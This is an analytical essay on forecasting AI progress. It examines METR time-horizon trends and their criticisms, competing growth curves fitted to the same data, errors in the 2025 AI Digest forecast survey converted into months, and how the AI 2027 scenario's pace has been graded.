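The main objection to all of these dates is that a horizon of 167 hours on METR's tasks may be a poor guide to when AI can do a month of someone's job. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic grading, and most jobs have none of these features.

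Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. He converted models' scores on Epoch AI's index into METR horizons at 80% success. These horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data for the same models, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The gaps equal 5.0 and 5.4 doublings, which take just under two years at 131 days each. If the gap were constant, performance in real work would trail METR's trend by about two years, and the forecast would still be useful.

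Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than the trend between June and October 2026. If so, the trend's slope is wrong, and no fixed delay could correct it. Unlike benchmark trends, this evidence is about the right quantity, but it covers only four months at one company, and Naam compares the internal data with horizons inferred from another index, not with METR's own measurements.

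METR had answered earlier critics in a note on limitations, written by one of the 2025 paper's main authors. He concedes much of the objection. He says he has no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5, and that a 50% horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to the model. He defends the long-run slope and the 2030 date it gives for a horizon of 167 hours. He also says it is fraught to speculate about the effects of horizons of months or years. METR has no tasks in which a person gives feedback along the way, so its data can't show whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or would need a manager.

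The best support for METR's side is an experiment in the 2025 paper. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on others of the same length but improved at a similar rate on both, which is consistent with an error of level. Still, even the messier tasks were graded automatically.

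Kinniment and colleagues included work that is harder to grade in their November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show how well models do work that requires judgement, but not yet how fast they are improving at it, so we can't tell whether their performance on that work is a constant two years behind the trend or falling further behind.

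## Four curves fitted to the same time-horizon data

METR forecasts dates by assuming that the time horizon will keep doubling at a steady pace. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, distant milestones will arrive years earlier than forecast. A 2026 analysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to METR's results. The curves fit the past data about equally well but give very different dates for reaching long horizons.

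### Tasks as exam questions

METR first estimates each model's horizon and then draws a line through the horizons. The 2026 analysis does both at once with item response theory, which educational testers have used since the 1960s. The theory gives each student an ability score and each question two numbers, its difficulty and how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones. Here the students are AI models and the questions are METR's tasks. The probability that model $m$ completes task $i$ is

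$$p = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big),$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the task's difficulty, $a_i$ is the sharpness, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function in METR's own formula. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

A task's difficulty is a linear function of the logarithm of the time people need to complete it, plus a random amount for each task. The random part is large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as a typical task 4.7 times as long. METR instead treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard.

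Ability depends on a model's release date, again with a random amount for each model. If ability rises in a straight line over time, the horizon grows exponentially. The four curves are four assumptions about how ability rises:

- The linear curve has a constant doubling time, which the analysis puts at 4.3 months.
- The quadratic curve keeps getting steeper, so its doubling time shrinks.
- The power-law curve can bend either way, and METR's data bend it upward.
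- The saturating curve levels off at a maximum ability.

One way to test fit is to leave out each result in turn, fit the model to the rest, and take the logarithm of the probability it gives to the missing result. The sums of these logarithms differ by at most about six points across the four curves. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, is 0.067 for all four.

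This test could hardly have distinguished between the curves. If, as is usual, it leaves out one model's result on one task, the model's many other results still show how capable it is, so the shape of the trend barely affects the prediction.

### The dates each curve gives

The table shows the average dates when each curve reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals in brackets. Some forecasters have used 125 years as the horizon an AI would need to take over all of a company's coding.

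| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The linear and quadratic curves are ten months apart at one month and 31 months apart at 125 years.

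These months seem to be calendar months of about 730 hours, not METR's working months of 167 hours. The newest model in the data is GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Working back from September 2028 to December 2025 at 4.3 months per doubling gives a horizon of about three and a half hours with 730-hour months, but only 49 minutes with 167-hour months. The first figure is much closer to METR's measurements. The linear curve would therefore reach METR's one-month milestone about nine months earlier than the table shows, around the end of 2027.

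The intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact. The dates also depend heavily on the priors, the probabilities that a Bayesian analysis assigns before using any data. AI coding assistants chose these priors, and *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* doesn't test others.

According to the same analysis, METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because the hardest tasks of a given length lower the average success rate. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons twice as long as METR's, and METR has since suggested that its own figures should perhaps rise by about 20%. If the analysis is right, the correction delays the 125-year date by 20 months on the linear curve but by only ten on the quadratic curve, which is much steeper by then.

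### A bend or a steady curve?

A METR employee objected that METR has data back to 2019, and that curves other than the linear one and a slightly bent power law would probably fit the early years badly. When all four curves were refitted to the full data, their scores were still within about three points of one another. But the longer series has a visible kink that no smooth curve fits well.

Korenblit then tried two straight lines joined at a bend. The best fit put the bend in early 2024, with a slope more than seven times as steep after it as before. In the weighted combination of the bent line and the single straight line that predicted best, the bent line got 64% of the weight, which Korenblit called a lean and not a clear win.

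Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared several curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence that the logarithm of METR's time horizon had accelerated, and attributed this to reasoning models. But a one-time increase in the growth rate in 2024 would also count as an acceleration, and it would give no reason to expect the doubling time to keep shrinking.

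Near-term results can rule out some curves. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, a position paper from February 2026, fitted an S-curve to the horizon itself and concluded that the point of fastest growth had already passed. An S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at that point, so on this fit, the horizon could never double again. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours at the time, and in April Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. The paper did say that its fit was meant to locate the turning point, not to forecast.

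### One year ahead and sixteen doublings ahead

An exponential is much harder to tell from a curve that is faster than exponential. Suppose the leading model has a horizon of five hours, and two forecasters both expect the next doubling to take four months. The first expects every later doubling to take four months as well. The second expects each doubling to take 10% less time than the last, so they take 4 months, 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on. In the second forecast, the time needed for $n$ doublings is

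$$4\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{n-1}) = 40\,(1 - 0.9^n)\ \text{months}.$$

After one year, the first forecast reaches 40 hours (three doublings) and the second reaches 52 hours (3.4 doublings). The gap of 0.4 doublings is about a month and a half of progress.

Measuring a single model couldn't resolve a gap that small. METR (2026) says that its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction and are wider for recent models. Its 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Even an exact measurement of 52 hours wouldn't prove the second forecaster right, because an exponential that doubles every three and a half months gives the same value.

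The gap in dates starts small and then becomes very large:

| Horizon | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Shrinking doubling time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours, a working week | 3 | 12 months | 10.8 months | 1.2 months |
| 160 hours, about a working month | 5 | 20 months | 16.4 months | 3.6 months |
| 5,120 hours, about 2.5 working years | 10 | 40 months | 26.1 months | 13.9 months |
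| 330,000 hours, about 160 working years | 16 | 64 months | 32.6 months | 31.4 months |

A value score would separate the forecasts after two years, when they reach 320 hours and about 2,100 hours. But this would require measuring horizons that long, and the longest task in METR's Time Horizon 1.1 takes 30 hours.

### Reaching infinity on a fixed date

The second forecast has no value at all after month 40. As $n$ grows, $0.9^n$ shrinks towards zero, so the total time gets ever closer to 40 months but never exceeds it. Every horizon, however long, arrives before then. In general, if the first doubling takes $T$ and each one takes a fraction $r$ of the time of the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after

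$$\frac{T}{1-r}.$$

This date is very sensitive to $r$. With a first doubling of four months, it is 80 months away if each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, and 27 months away if each takes 15% less.

Forecasts built on such a curve are just as sensitive. The timelines model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has a setting that works like $r$. Changing it from 0.92 to 1, which makes growth exponential, moves the predicted arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045, according to *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa found that the setting could move the predicted date of a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the setting's value, and he left the setting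 out of his own model.

Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity. The quadratic curve is finite on every date, and so is a curve whose doublings take 4 months, 2 months, 4/3 of a month, 1 month and so on, because the total time grows without limit even though the doubling times shrink toward zero. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) warns that near the border between growth that stays finite and growth that reaches infinity, it is extremely hard to tell from data which is under way. The four-curve analysis also included a curve that becomes infinite on a fixed date, and METR's data hardly changed the prior estimate of that date.

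### Should the trend bend upward?

The data aren't enough to choose between the curves, so the dispute is mostly about what a time horizon means. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) argues that AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. Such a system would have an infinite horizon, which a steady exponential never reaches, so the trend must at some point become faster than exponential.

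The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* suggests how this could happen. People handle long projects with general skills such as planning, learning and breaking work into stages. Going from a one-second horizon to a one-day horizon should take more new skills than going from one year to 100,000 years, although each is roughly a 100,000-fold increase.

The first argument depends on how the horizon is defined. If it is the task length beyond which you would do better to hire a person, an AI that beats people at everything has an infinite horizon. METR's definition uses the AI's own success rate, which can keep falling with task length even for an AI that is better than any person. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* makes this objection in terms of errors. If an AI has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work, its chance of finishing a task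 of $h$ hours is $0.99^h$, which falls to one half at 69 hours. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% extends the horizon to 693 hours, but only an error rate of zero makes it infinite.

How often a mistake is fatal depends on the task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* points out that on well-specified software tasks, an AI can keep testing and correcting its work, so a mistake usually isn't fatal. It concludes that horizons on such tasks are already growing faster than exponentially. That may be right for those tasks, but it is weaker evidence about work that is hard to check.

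Hilton, in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, makes the fullest case for keeping the exponential. He expects AI to speed up its own development eventually, and thinks a faster-than-exponential trend is then fairly likely. His objection is to reading one into current measurements, a fit to which he would give no more than about 5% weight. He gives several reasons:

- The recent speedup came from training reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which started from a small amount of computation. Once that training costs as much as older methods, its growth has to slow.
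- Doubling the length of a task halves how often the AI gets feedback, so training should take about twice the computation. Exponential growth in computation would then give exponential growth in horizons.
- A project of ten million human-years may be much harder than ten projects of a million years each, because somebody has to combine the results.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project agreed that the data barely distinguish the two curves. His group prefers the faster one for conceptual reasons, and he finds it very unintuitive that extending the time horizon from one million years to ten million should be as hard as extending it from one hour to ten. The slowdown Hilton expected had not come by November 2026, when the doubling time was reportedly about 3.6 months, but an exponential at the recent pace explains that as well as the faster curve does.

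Even if the argument from infinity is correct, it doesn't give a date. The trend could stay exponential up to a horizon of several years and then jump, or it could already be bending. In its update for the second quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project listed this disagreement among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons, because people who disagree about the bend get very different dates from the same data. It was also unsure which horizon, if any, corresponds to full automation of coding. It now gives most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers, a measure for which it thinks the shape of the curve matters less.

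### What a backtest on dates could add

A date-based backtest could fit each curve to the models released up to the end of 2023, for example, and compare the dates it predicts for reaching one hour, five hours and 12 hours with the actual dates. Unlike the leave-one-out test, this would test each curve only on models released after those used to fit it. It would also directly address the disputed question of whether successive doublings are taking less time.

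The test would still be weak, because each doubling in the example above takes at most 12 days less than the one before, while new frontier models arrive about seven weeks apart. A difference could show up only once these reductions had added up over many doublings.

METR's history spans about 16 doublings, from GPT-2's two seconds to the 40 hours of late 2026, and going from five hours to 160 working years takes the same number. But a curve that dated all of those past doublings correctly would have shown only how AI progressed from seconds to a working week. The argument for an upward bend is about skills that matter between months and centuries, and no past milestone lies in that range. A curve can therefore date near milestones accurately and still have an error of years, or an infinite one, on distant milestones.

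Backtests can't cover feedback from AI research either. METR notes that backtesting Kwa's simpler model is probably not feasible, because the model mainly describes AI automating research, and AI did very little of that before 2025.

Both sides recommend limits on how far to extend the line. Hilton would use the last year of data to forecast one year ahead and the last five years to forecast five. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* suggests that a trend will probably last about as long as it already has. The faster pace began in early 2024, so at the end of 2026 this rule supports extending it to about late 2029. The linear curve reaches a 125-year horizon almost three years after that.

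## The 2025 survey of AI forecasts

AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, ran a survey asking where AI would stand on 31 December 2025, about a year after each forecast was made. The shape of a growth curve matters much less over one year than over a decade. The questions covered benchmark scores, company revenue and public opinion, and time is the only unit in which forecast errors on all three can be measured.

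The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Most of them heard about it through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and they did not represent any wider population. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, found that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

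Three of the five benchmarks were the ones Pimpale and colleagues had forecast. The other two were OSWorld, which tests simple jobs on a computer such as adding page numbers to a document, and FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The revenue question asked for the combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The last question in the table asked what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem in Gallup's monthly poll.

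| Question | Starting value in the survey | Median forecast | Result | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | −$14.4 billion |
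| Public concern | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | +1.4 points |

Two starting values changed because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. Four other questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the danger its models pose in areas such as cybersecurity. Respondents answered these with probabilities, so there is no value error to convert into months.

### Points and dollars

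The median forecast was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench and $14.4 billion too low on revenue. These errors are in different units, and which looks larger depends on how a scorer converts them to a common scale. As a percentage of the result, the revenue miss looks larger, since the revenue forecast was 47% too low and the Cybench forecast 24% too low. But a scorer could just as well count the tasks that AI failed. Forecasters expected AI to fail 38% of the tasks on Cybench, and it failed 18%. The Cybench miss then looks larger, because the expected failure rate was 2.1 times the actual rate, while actual revenue was 1.9 times the forecast.

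### The same misses in months

Neither Epoch AI nor the organisers converted the errors to time, but this can be done from their figures. The forecast's slope is the slope of a line from the survey's starting value to the median forecast 12 months later. For revenue, going from $4.7 billion to $16 billion takes 1.77 doublings, or one every 6.8 months. The forecast was too low by 0.93 of a doubling, which is 6.3 months at that rate. On this line, the three companies would not have reached $30.4 billion until July 2026.

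Dividing by the actual slope instead requires the true starting values, some of which became known only later. Epoch AI estimates that combined revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. It then grew to $30.4 billion, doubling every 5.3 months on average. At a steady pace, revenue would have passed $16 billion at the start of August 2025, five months earlier than forecast.

The table uses logarithms for revenue, log-odds for the percentages and the untransformed score for RE-Bench. The first column uses starting values of 55% for SWE-bench and 24% for FrontierMath. The second uses 62% for SWE-bench, the record by the end of December 2024, and 45% for Cybench.

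| Question | Months, forecast's slope | Months, actual slope |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 11.1 too late | 7.2 too late |
| Revenue | 6.3 too late | 4.9 too late |
| OSWorld | 4.5 too late | 3.3 too late |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3.7 too early | 6.9 too early |
| RE-Bench | less than 1 too late | less than 1 too late |
| FrontierMath | less than 1 too late | less than 1 too late |

Revenue had the largest percentage error of these six, but Cybench had the largest error in months, whether measured with the forecast's slope or the actual slope. Revenue ranks second with the forecast's slope and third with the actual slope, behind Cybench and SWE-bench. The line that Pimpale and colleagues drew for Cybench also gives an error of about seven months.

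SWE-bench moves so much because its record rose slowly in 2025. At the end of the year the record was still seven points short of 88%, and at that pace it would have taken until late July 2026 to get there. Claude Mythos Preview passed 88% on 7 April, so the dated record gives an error of just over three months. Starting the forecast line at o3's 71.7% would give an error of six months, but the organisers rejected that score because OpenAI had taken the best of five attempts.

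Where the survey gave some history, earlier growth rates are a third option. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $1.3 billion in October 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, doubling every 6.8 months. The median forecast implied the same pace, so the error is again 6.3 months. On OSWorld, the best score had risen from 12% to 24.5% since April 2024, and at that pace the error was about five months.

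The OSWorld figure has other problems. Epoch AI first recorded the result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The first value would have made the error only two months on the forecast's slope. The benchmark's maintainers also changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so the starting score and the result come from partly different tests.

For public concern, the value error doesn't convert to a useful date error because the trend is too close to flat, as with Farmer and Lafond's slowest technologies. The forecast of 2% was too high by 1.7 doublings, which is nine months at the forecast's rate of growth. But concern rose only from 0.45% to 0.625% during the year, and at that pace it would have reached 2% three and a half years late. If the starting value is instead the 0.38% average for the last four months of 2024, the delay is a little over two years. If only the result is changed, to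 Gallup's 1% for December 2025 alone, the delay is ten months.

### Out-of-date starting points

Forecasters could have predicted growth correctly and still missed the final value because the survey's starting values were too low. The starting value for revenue, $4.7 billion, used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The starting value for Cybench was 35%, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. Binksmith and colleagues say they didn't know about that result while the survey was running.

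If respondents had expected the same growth from the corrected starting values, they would have forecast $21.8 billion for revenue, 71% for Cybench and 91% for SWE-bench. Converted to months using the forecast's slope, the revenue error would fall from 6.3 months to 3.3, and the Cybench error from 11.1 to 6.6. The SWE-bench error would grow from 3.7 months to 5.6, because the forecast was already too high and a higher starting value raises it further. Revenue, the largest miss in percentage terms, would then be a smaller miss in months than Cybench, SWE-bench and OSWorld.

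Epoch AI thinks the outdated figure explains less than this. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, a forecast that would have been five months late. The scenario *AI 2027*, written a few months later with newer data, forecast $18 billion for OpenAI alone. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the actual figure at about $20 billion.

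Respondents might also have confused annualized revenue with total revenue for the year, which is lower when a company is growing fast. Epoch AI checked the 33 written explanations for this question. Nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and only two to full-year revenue, so this confusion probably wasn't the main cause.

### Cotra's forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, whose 2026 forecast for METR's time horizon also proved too low, entered the survey on 13 December 2024 and came third. In her review on Planned Obsolescence, she says she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and "completely bombed" the revenue question. She had misread it as asking for total revenue, but concluded that this made no difference because she must have multiplied the survey's starting value to get her answer.

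Her revenue forecast was about $17 billion, slightly better than the median.

| Revenue forecast | Value error | Months, forecast's slope | Months, actual slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey median, $16 billion | −0.93 doublings | 6.3 too late | 4.9 too late |
| Cotra, $17 billion | −0.84 doublings | 5.4 too late | 4.5 too late |

Cotra's forecast was bound to score better on every measure, because both forecasts started from the same value and were too low, so the higher one had the smaller value error and the steeper line. She suspected that the starting value caused much of her miss and that she had been only somewhat too pessimistic. The conversion supports her, since the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $23 billion, two and a half months late.

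For the benchmarks, we know only the direction of her errors, so we can't say whether she or the median was closer on SWE-bench, where both were too high. She says she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. The median was too low on OSWorld and Cybench, so if she was too high on those, the better forecaster could depend on whether we score errors in value or in arrival date. For example, a hypothetical forecast of 88% on OSWorld would have been 15 points too high, a larger error than the median's 12.6 points. Converted to time using the forecast's own slope, it would have been just under four months too early, a smaller error than the median's four and a half months.

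Cotra had the bad luck to forecast FrontierMath a week before o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24%. The survey's median of 40% has near-zero error in the main table because it combines forecasts made before and after o3's announcement. Epoch AI found that the earlier group's median was about 30 points too low and the later group's about 10 points too high. Using each group's own slope, the earlier group's forecast was about a year late and the later group's about four months early.

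### Should forecasters update?

Epoch AI concluded that respondents were mostly right about benchmarks and had a mixed record on real-world effects. Its analysis described the revenue miss as the survey's most striking result. The contrast between benchmarks and revenue is much weaker when the errors are measured in months. The revenue forecast was five or six months late and the Cybench forecast was seven to eleven months late, partly because both started from outdated values.

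Forecasts for Cybench, a hacking test, were also too low partly because many respondents thought companies would avoid reporting high scores for fear of attracting scrutiny. A forecaster who expected this could guess too low even after judging the models' abilities correctly.

Revenue does stand out when the misses are compared with forecasters' stated uncertainty. Respondents could give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and a minority gave valid ones, between 111 and 149 people per question. Only 58% of the revenue ranges contained the result, the lowest share of any question, compared with 70% for Cybench and 87% for SWE-bench. Forecasters were therefore more overconfident about revenue than about Cybench, even though their Cybench forecasts were further off in time.

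Epoch AI advised that forecasters as a whole shouldn't update much from having overestimated SWE-bench scores. It thought their reasons had been sound. For instance, companies were working hard on the benchmark, and scores often rise quickly once a benchmark is half solved. It also said the shortfall might be due to chance. The later record supports this caution, since a forecaster who responded to the miss by predicting much slower progress in 2026 would have been wrong by April.

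The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* inferred that because the benchmark forecasts were about right, AI was "naively" on track for the respondents' median date for human-level AI, 2030. Across the five benchmarks, the forecasts were on average one to three months late, depending on the slope. An error of that size every year would bring a date five years away forward by roughly four to eleven months, so the inference still roughly holds once the errors are converted to time. But the average is small partly because the error on SWE-bench cancels some of the others. Ignoring direction, the errors average about four months, a third of the lead time.

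The benchmark results also gave little evidence about whether 2030 was the right date. People who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly better than people who expected it by then, but Epoch AI found that the difference was well within what chance would produce. It points out that someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still expect human-level AI to arrive late, because they think benchmarks reveal little about how close it is.

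## The AI 2027 scenario and its pace of progress

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) forecasts a whole path, whereas each forecast in the survey was for a single date. The scenario, published on 3 April 2025, ends with a "takeoff" during 2027, in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence. It gives figures along the way for benchmark scores, computing power, company finances and more, so a scorer can work out how fast the world is moving along the path.

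In February 2026, the AI Futures Project compared actual progress with its AI 2027 scenario using a pace ratio, the speed of actual progress divided by the speed forecast. A ratio of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast as forecast. The method is to write a detailed scenario, wait, check whether events are roughly following it and, if they are, stretch or squeeze the rest of the timeline to match the actual pace.

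For a single milestone, let $\tau_F$ be the time from publication to the milestone's date in the scenario, and $\tau_A$ the time it actually took. The simplest pace ratio is

$$R = \frac{\tau_F}{\tau_A} = 1 + \frac{D}{\tau_A},$$

where $D$ is the arrival-date error, which is negative for a forecast that was too early. The ratio thus compares the date error with the time that has passed since publication. If the forecast and actual lines are both straight and start at the same level, $R$ is also the actual slope divided by the forecast slope.

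### One valuation scored three ways

OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario's fictional leading company reaches $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI had reached that level by October.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Value error in June | $500 billion against $300 billion | +0.74 doublings |
| Arrival-date error | June minus October | −4 months |
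| Pace ratio | 2 months divided by 6 months | 0.33 |

The first row assumes that OpenAI was still worth $300 billion in June. If its value had instead climbed steadily from April to October, it would have been about $356 billion in June, and the value error would be 0.49 doublings. Dividing that by the actual slope gives four months again.

The pace ratio is the most sensitive of the three to how dates are counted, because the forecast covered such a short period. Counting from 3 April to the last day of each month gives periods of 2.9 and 6.9 months and raises the ratio from 0.33 to 0.42. The project's own figure was 0.44.

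A private company's valuation also changes in steps, usually only when investors buy shares at a new price. By the spring of 2026, the leading AI companies were valued at close to the $1 trillion that the scenario gives for April 2026. The project then judged valuation to be about on trend, only a few months after grading it at less than half the scenario's pace.

### The two gradings

The February grading covered 15 numerical predictions, using results up to the end of 2025. From these, the project estimated that progress ran at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. It judged that most of the qualitative predictions, such as AI agents being impressive but often unreliable, were on pace.

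| Category | Result in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 74.5% in mid-2025, against a forecast of 85% |
| Time horizon at 80% success | pace ratio of 1.04 or 0.66 |
| Revenue and valuation | pace ratio of 0.80 on average |
| Speedup of AI software research | pace ratio of 0.17 |
| Computing power | mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

The 65% depends on how the project weighted these results. With equal weights, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 are about computing power, so that category makes up almost half of a simple average. The project instead averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave 58 to 66%. It argued that most of its uncertainty concerns what a given amount of computing power can achieve, and that other indicators track this more directly. This is reasonable, but the choice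 of weights affects the result about as much as six months of new evidence did.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at roughly 70 to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In the meantime, they had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts and the late-2025 forecasts of computing power from the list of predictions, and had left out the computing budget of the leading Chinese company for lack of data. They had also split the research speedup into one figure for public models and another for the companies' internal models.

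The two results therefore aren't directly comparable. The SWE-bench forecast was among the slowest items in February, when the record had covered only 16% of the distance, in log-odds, from the scenario's starting score of 72% to 85%. Removing such an item raises the average even if nothing in the world has changed. But the August average also included that month's largest miss, on public concern about AI, which hadn't increased in the survey used to measure it. One of the forecasters later said that they perhaps should have excluded this item, since public attention doesn't make AI advance faster or slower.

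### From a pace ratio to a date

The scenario's takeoff starts in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months take 21/0.65, or about 32 months, which moves the start to December 2027. The scenario's takeoff ends 33 months after publication, and the same adjustment moves the end to mid-2029. The project published these adjusted dates.

| Pace ratio | Months until the takeoff starts | Start | End |
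|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 0.90 | 23 | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 0.75 | 28 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.65 | 32 | December 2027 | June 2029 |

The calculation assumes that the speed ratio measured on benchmark scores and revenue in 2025 stays the same through 2027 and applies equally to AI systems automating research that year.

The AI Futures Project doubted this because it expected growth in training compute and in the companies' research staff to slow. When it put the 65% pace into its timelines model and added the slowdown, the takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. A takeoff starting in mid-2028 would mean that the world covered the remaining 15 months of the scenario at about half speed. The model leaves out AI's help with designing better chips, which would make the takeoff earlier.

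The forecasters didn't rely heavily on these dates. In February, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029, later than even the adjusted start. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it had moved to mid-2028 by April. In August his median was November 2027, which he had shifted by only one month to account for the pace ratio.

A ratio below 1 also doesn't mean that Kokotajlo and colleagues expected faster progress than occurred. They explained in a note added to the scenario in November 2025 that 2027 was their most likely year for human-level AI and that their medians were somewhat later. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the scenario has one in March 2027. A pace ratio of 0.33 to 0.40 would have matched his median, so progress at 0.65 was faster than he expected.

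Part of the gap comes from how people write scenarios. A writer who always picks the most likely next step usually ends up with a story that moves too fast. A step can take far longer than expected but can't take less than zero time, so the delays tend to outweigh the time saved.

### One month late or 20% slower

Readers had been arguing about the scenario's pace since the autumn of 2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a review on the forum LessWrong, examined the forecast that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, which the reviewer took to mean August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% on 29 September. The reviewer called this three points short and one month late, and concluded that progress was "weeks, not months" behind the scenario.

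A commenter replied that August was only about four months after publication, so a one-month delay meant progress was 20 to 25% slower than forecast. Both descriptions are correct, because taking five months instead of four is a date error of one month and a pace ratio of 0.80. If the forecast date had been two years away, the same delay would have given a ratio of 0.96, and few people would have objected.

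The two descriptions lead to different forecasts, however. If the scenario is a month late, its January 2027 becomes February 2027. If the world is moving at 80% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months to January 2027 become 26, which moves the date to June. The reviewer did the second calculation in the comments and still thought five months was a small delay. For progress 33% slower, they added a third to 21 and got 28 months. They should have divided 21 by two thirds, which gives about 31.

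A scorer needs a second, much later result to tell whether the delay is fixed or growing. The August grading could have provided one if the list of predictions had stayed the same. A ratio of 0.65 at the end of 2025 is equivalent to a delay of about three months. If that delay had stayed the same until mid-August 2026, the ratio would have risen to 0.81, in the middle of the range that Lifland and colleagues reported. So the higher ratio doesn't show that progress sped up relative to the scenario after 2025. If the delay is fixed, the takeoff would start around April 2027, eight months sooner than a constant ratio of 0.65 implies.

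As of September 2025, no model had reached 85% on SWE-bench, so the forecast milestone was unresolved and one month was only the minimum delay. The highest reported score passed 85% in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. The forecast was therefore seven months too early, measured from the end of August 2025, and the pace ratio was about 0.41.

Another commenter had come close to this. They pointed out that the best reported score had risen by only 1.8 points in the four months since May, and that at this rate it would take nearly seven more months to reach 85%. That implied arrival in the second half of April 2026. The forecast was partly lucky, since the record reached 85% in a single jump rather than at a steady rate.

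### Which scores count

The two sides also disagreed about the actual scores. The 82% came from a setup in which the model makes many attempts in parallel and a second model picks one to submit. The AI Futures Project used 74.5%, the best single-attempt result in August, which came from Claude Opus 4.1. The top score on the benchmark's official leaderboard, which gives every model the same resources, had been about 75% since June.

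*Checking in on AI-2027* counts the parallel attempts because a benchmark measures what a model can do, not what it costs. A commenter objected that running so many attempts could cost more than paying a person to do the work, and that the model choosing among the attempts might not do as well on other projects.

The pace ratio depends heavily on whether single or parallel attempts are used. With single attempts, the record rose from 72% to 74.5% by August, or 16% of the way to 85% in log-odds. With parallel attempts, it rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 70.3% to 80%, or 60% of the way. The project's starting score is also open to question because, according to the same commenter, the highest score on the official site was 65.4% when the scenario came out.

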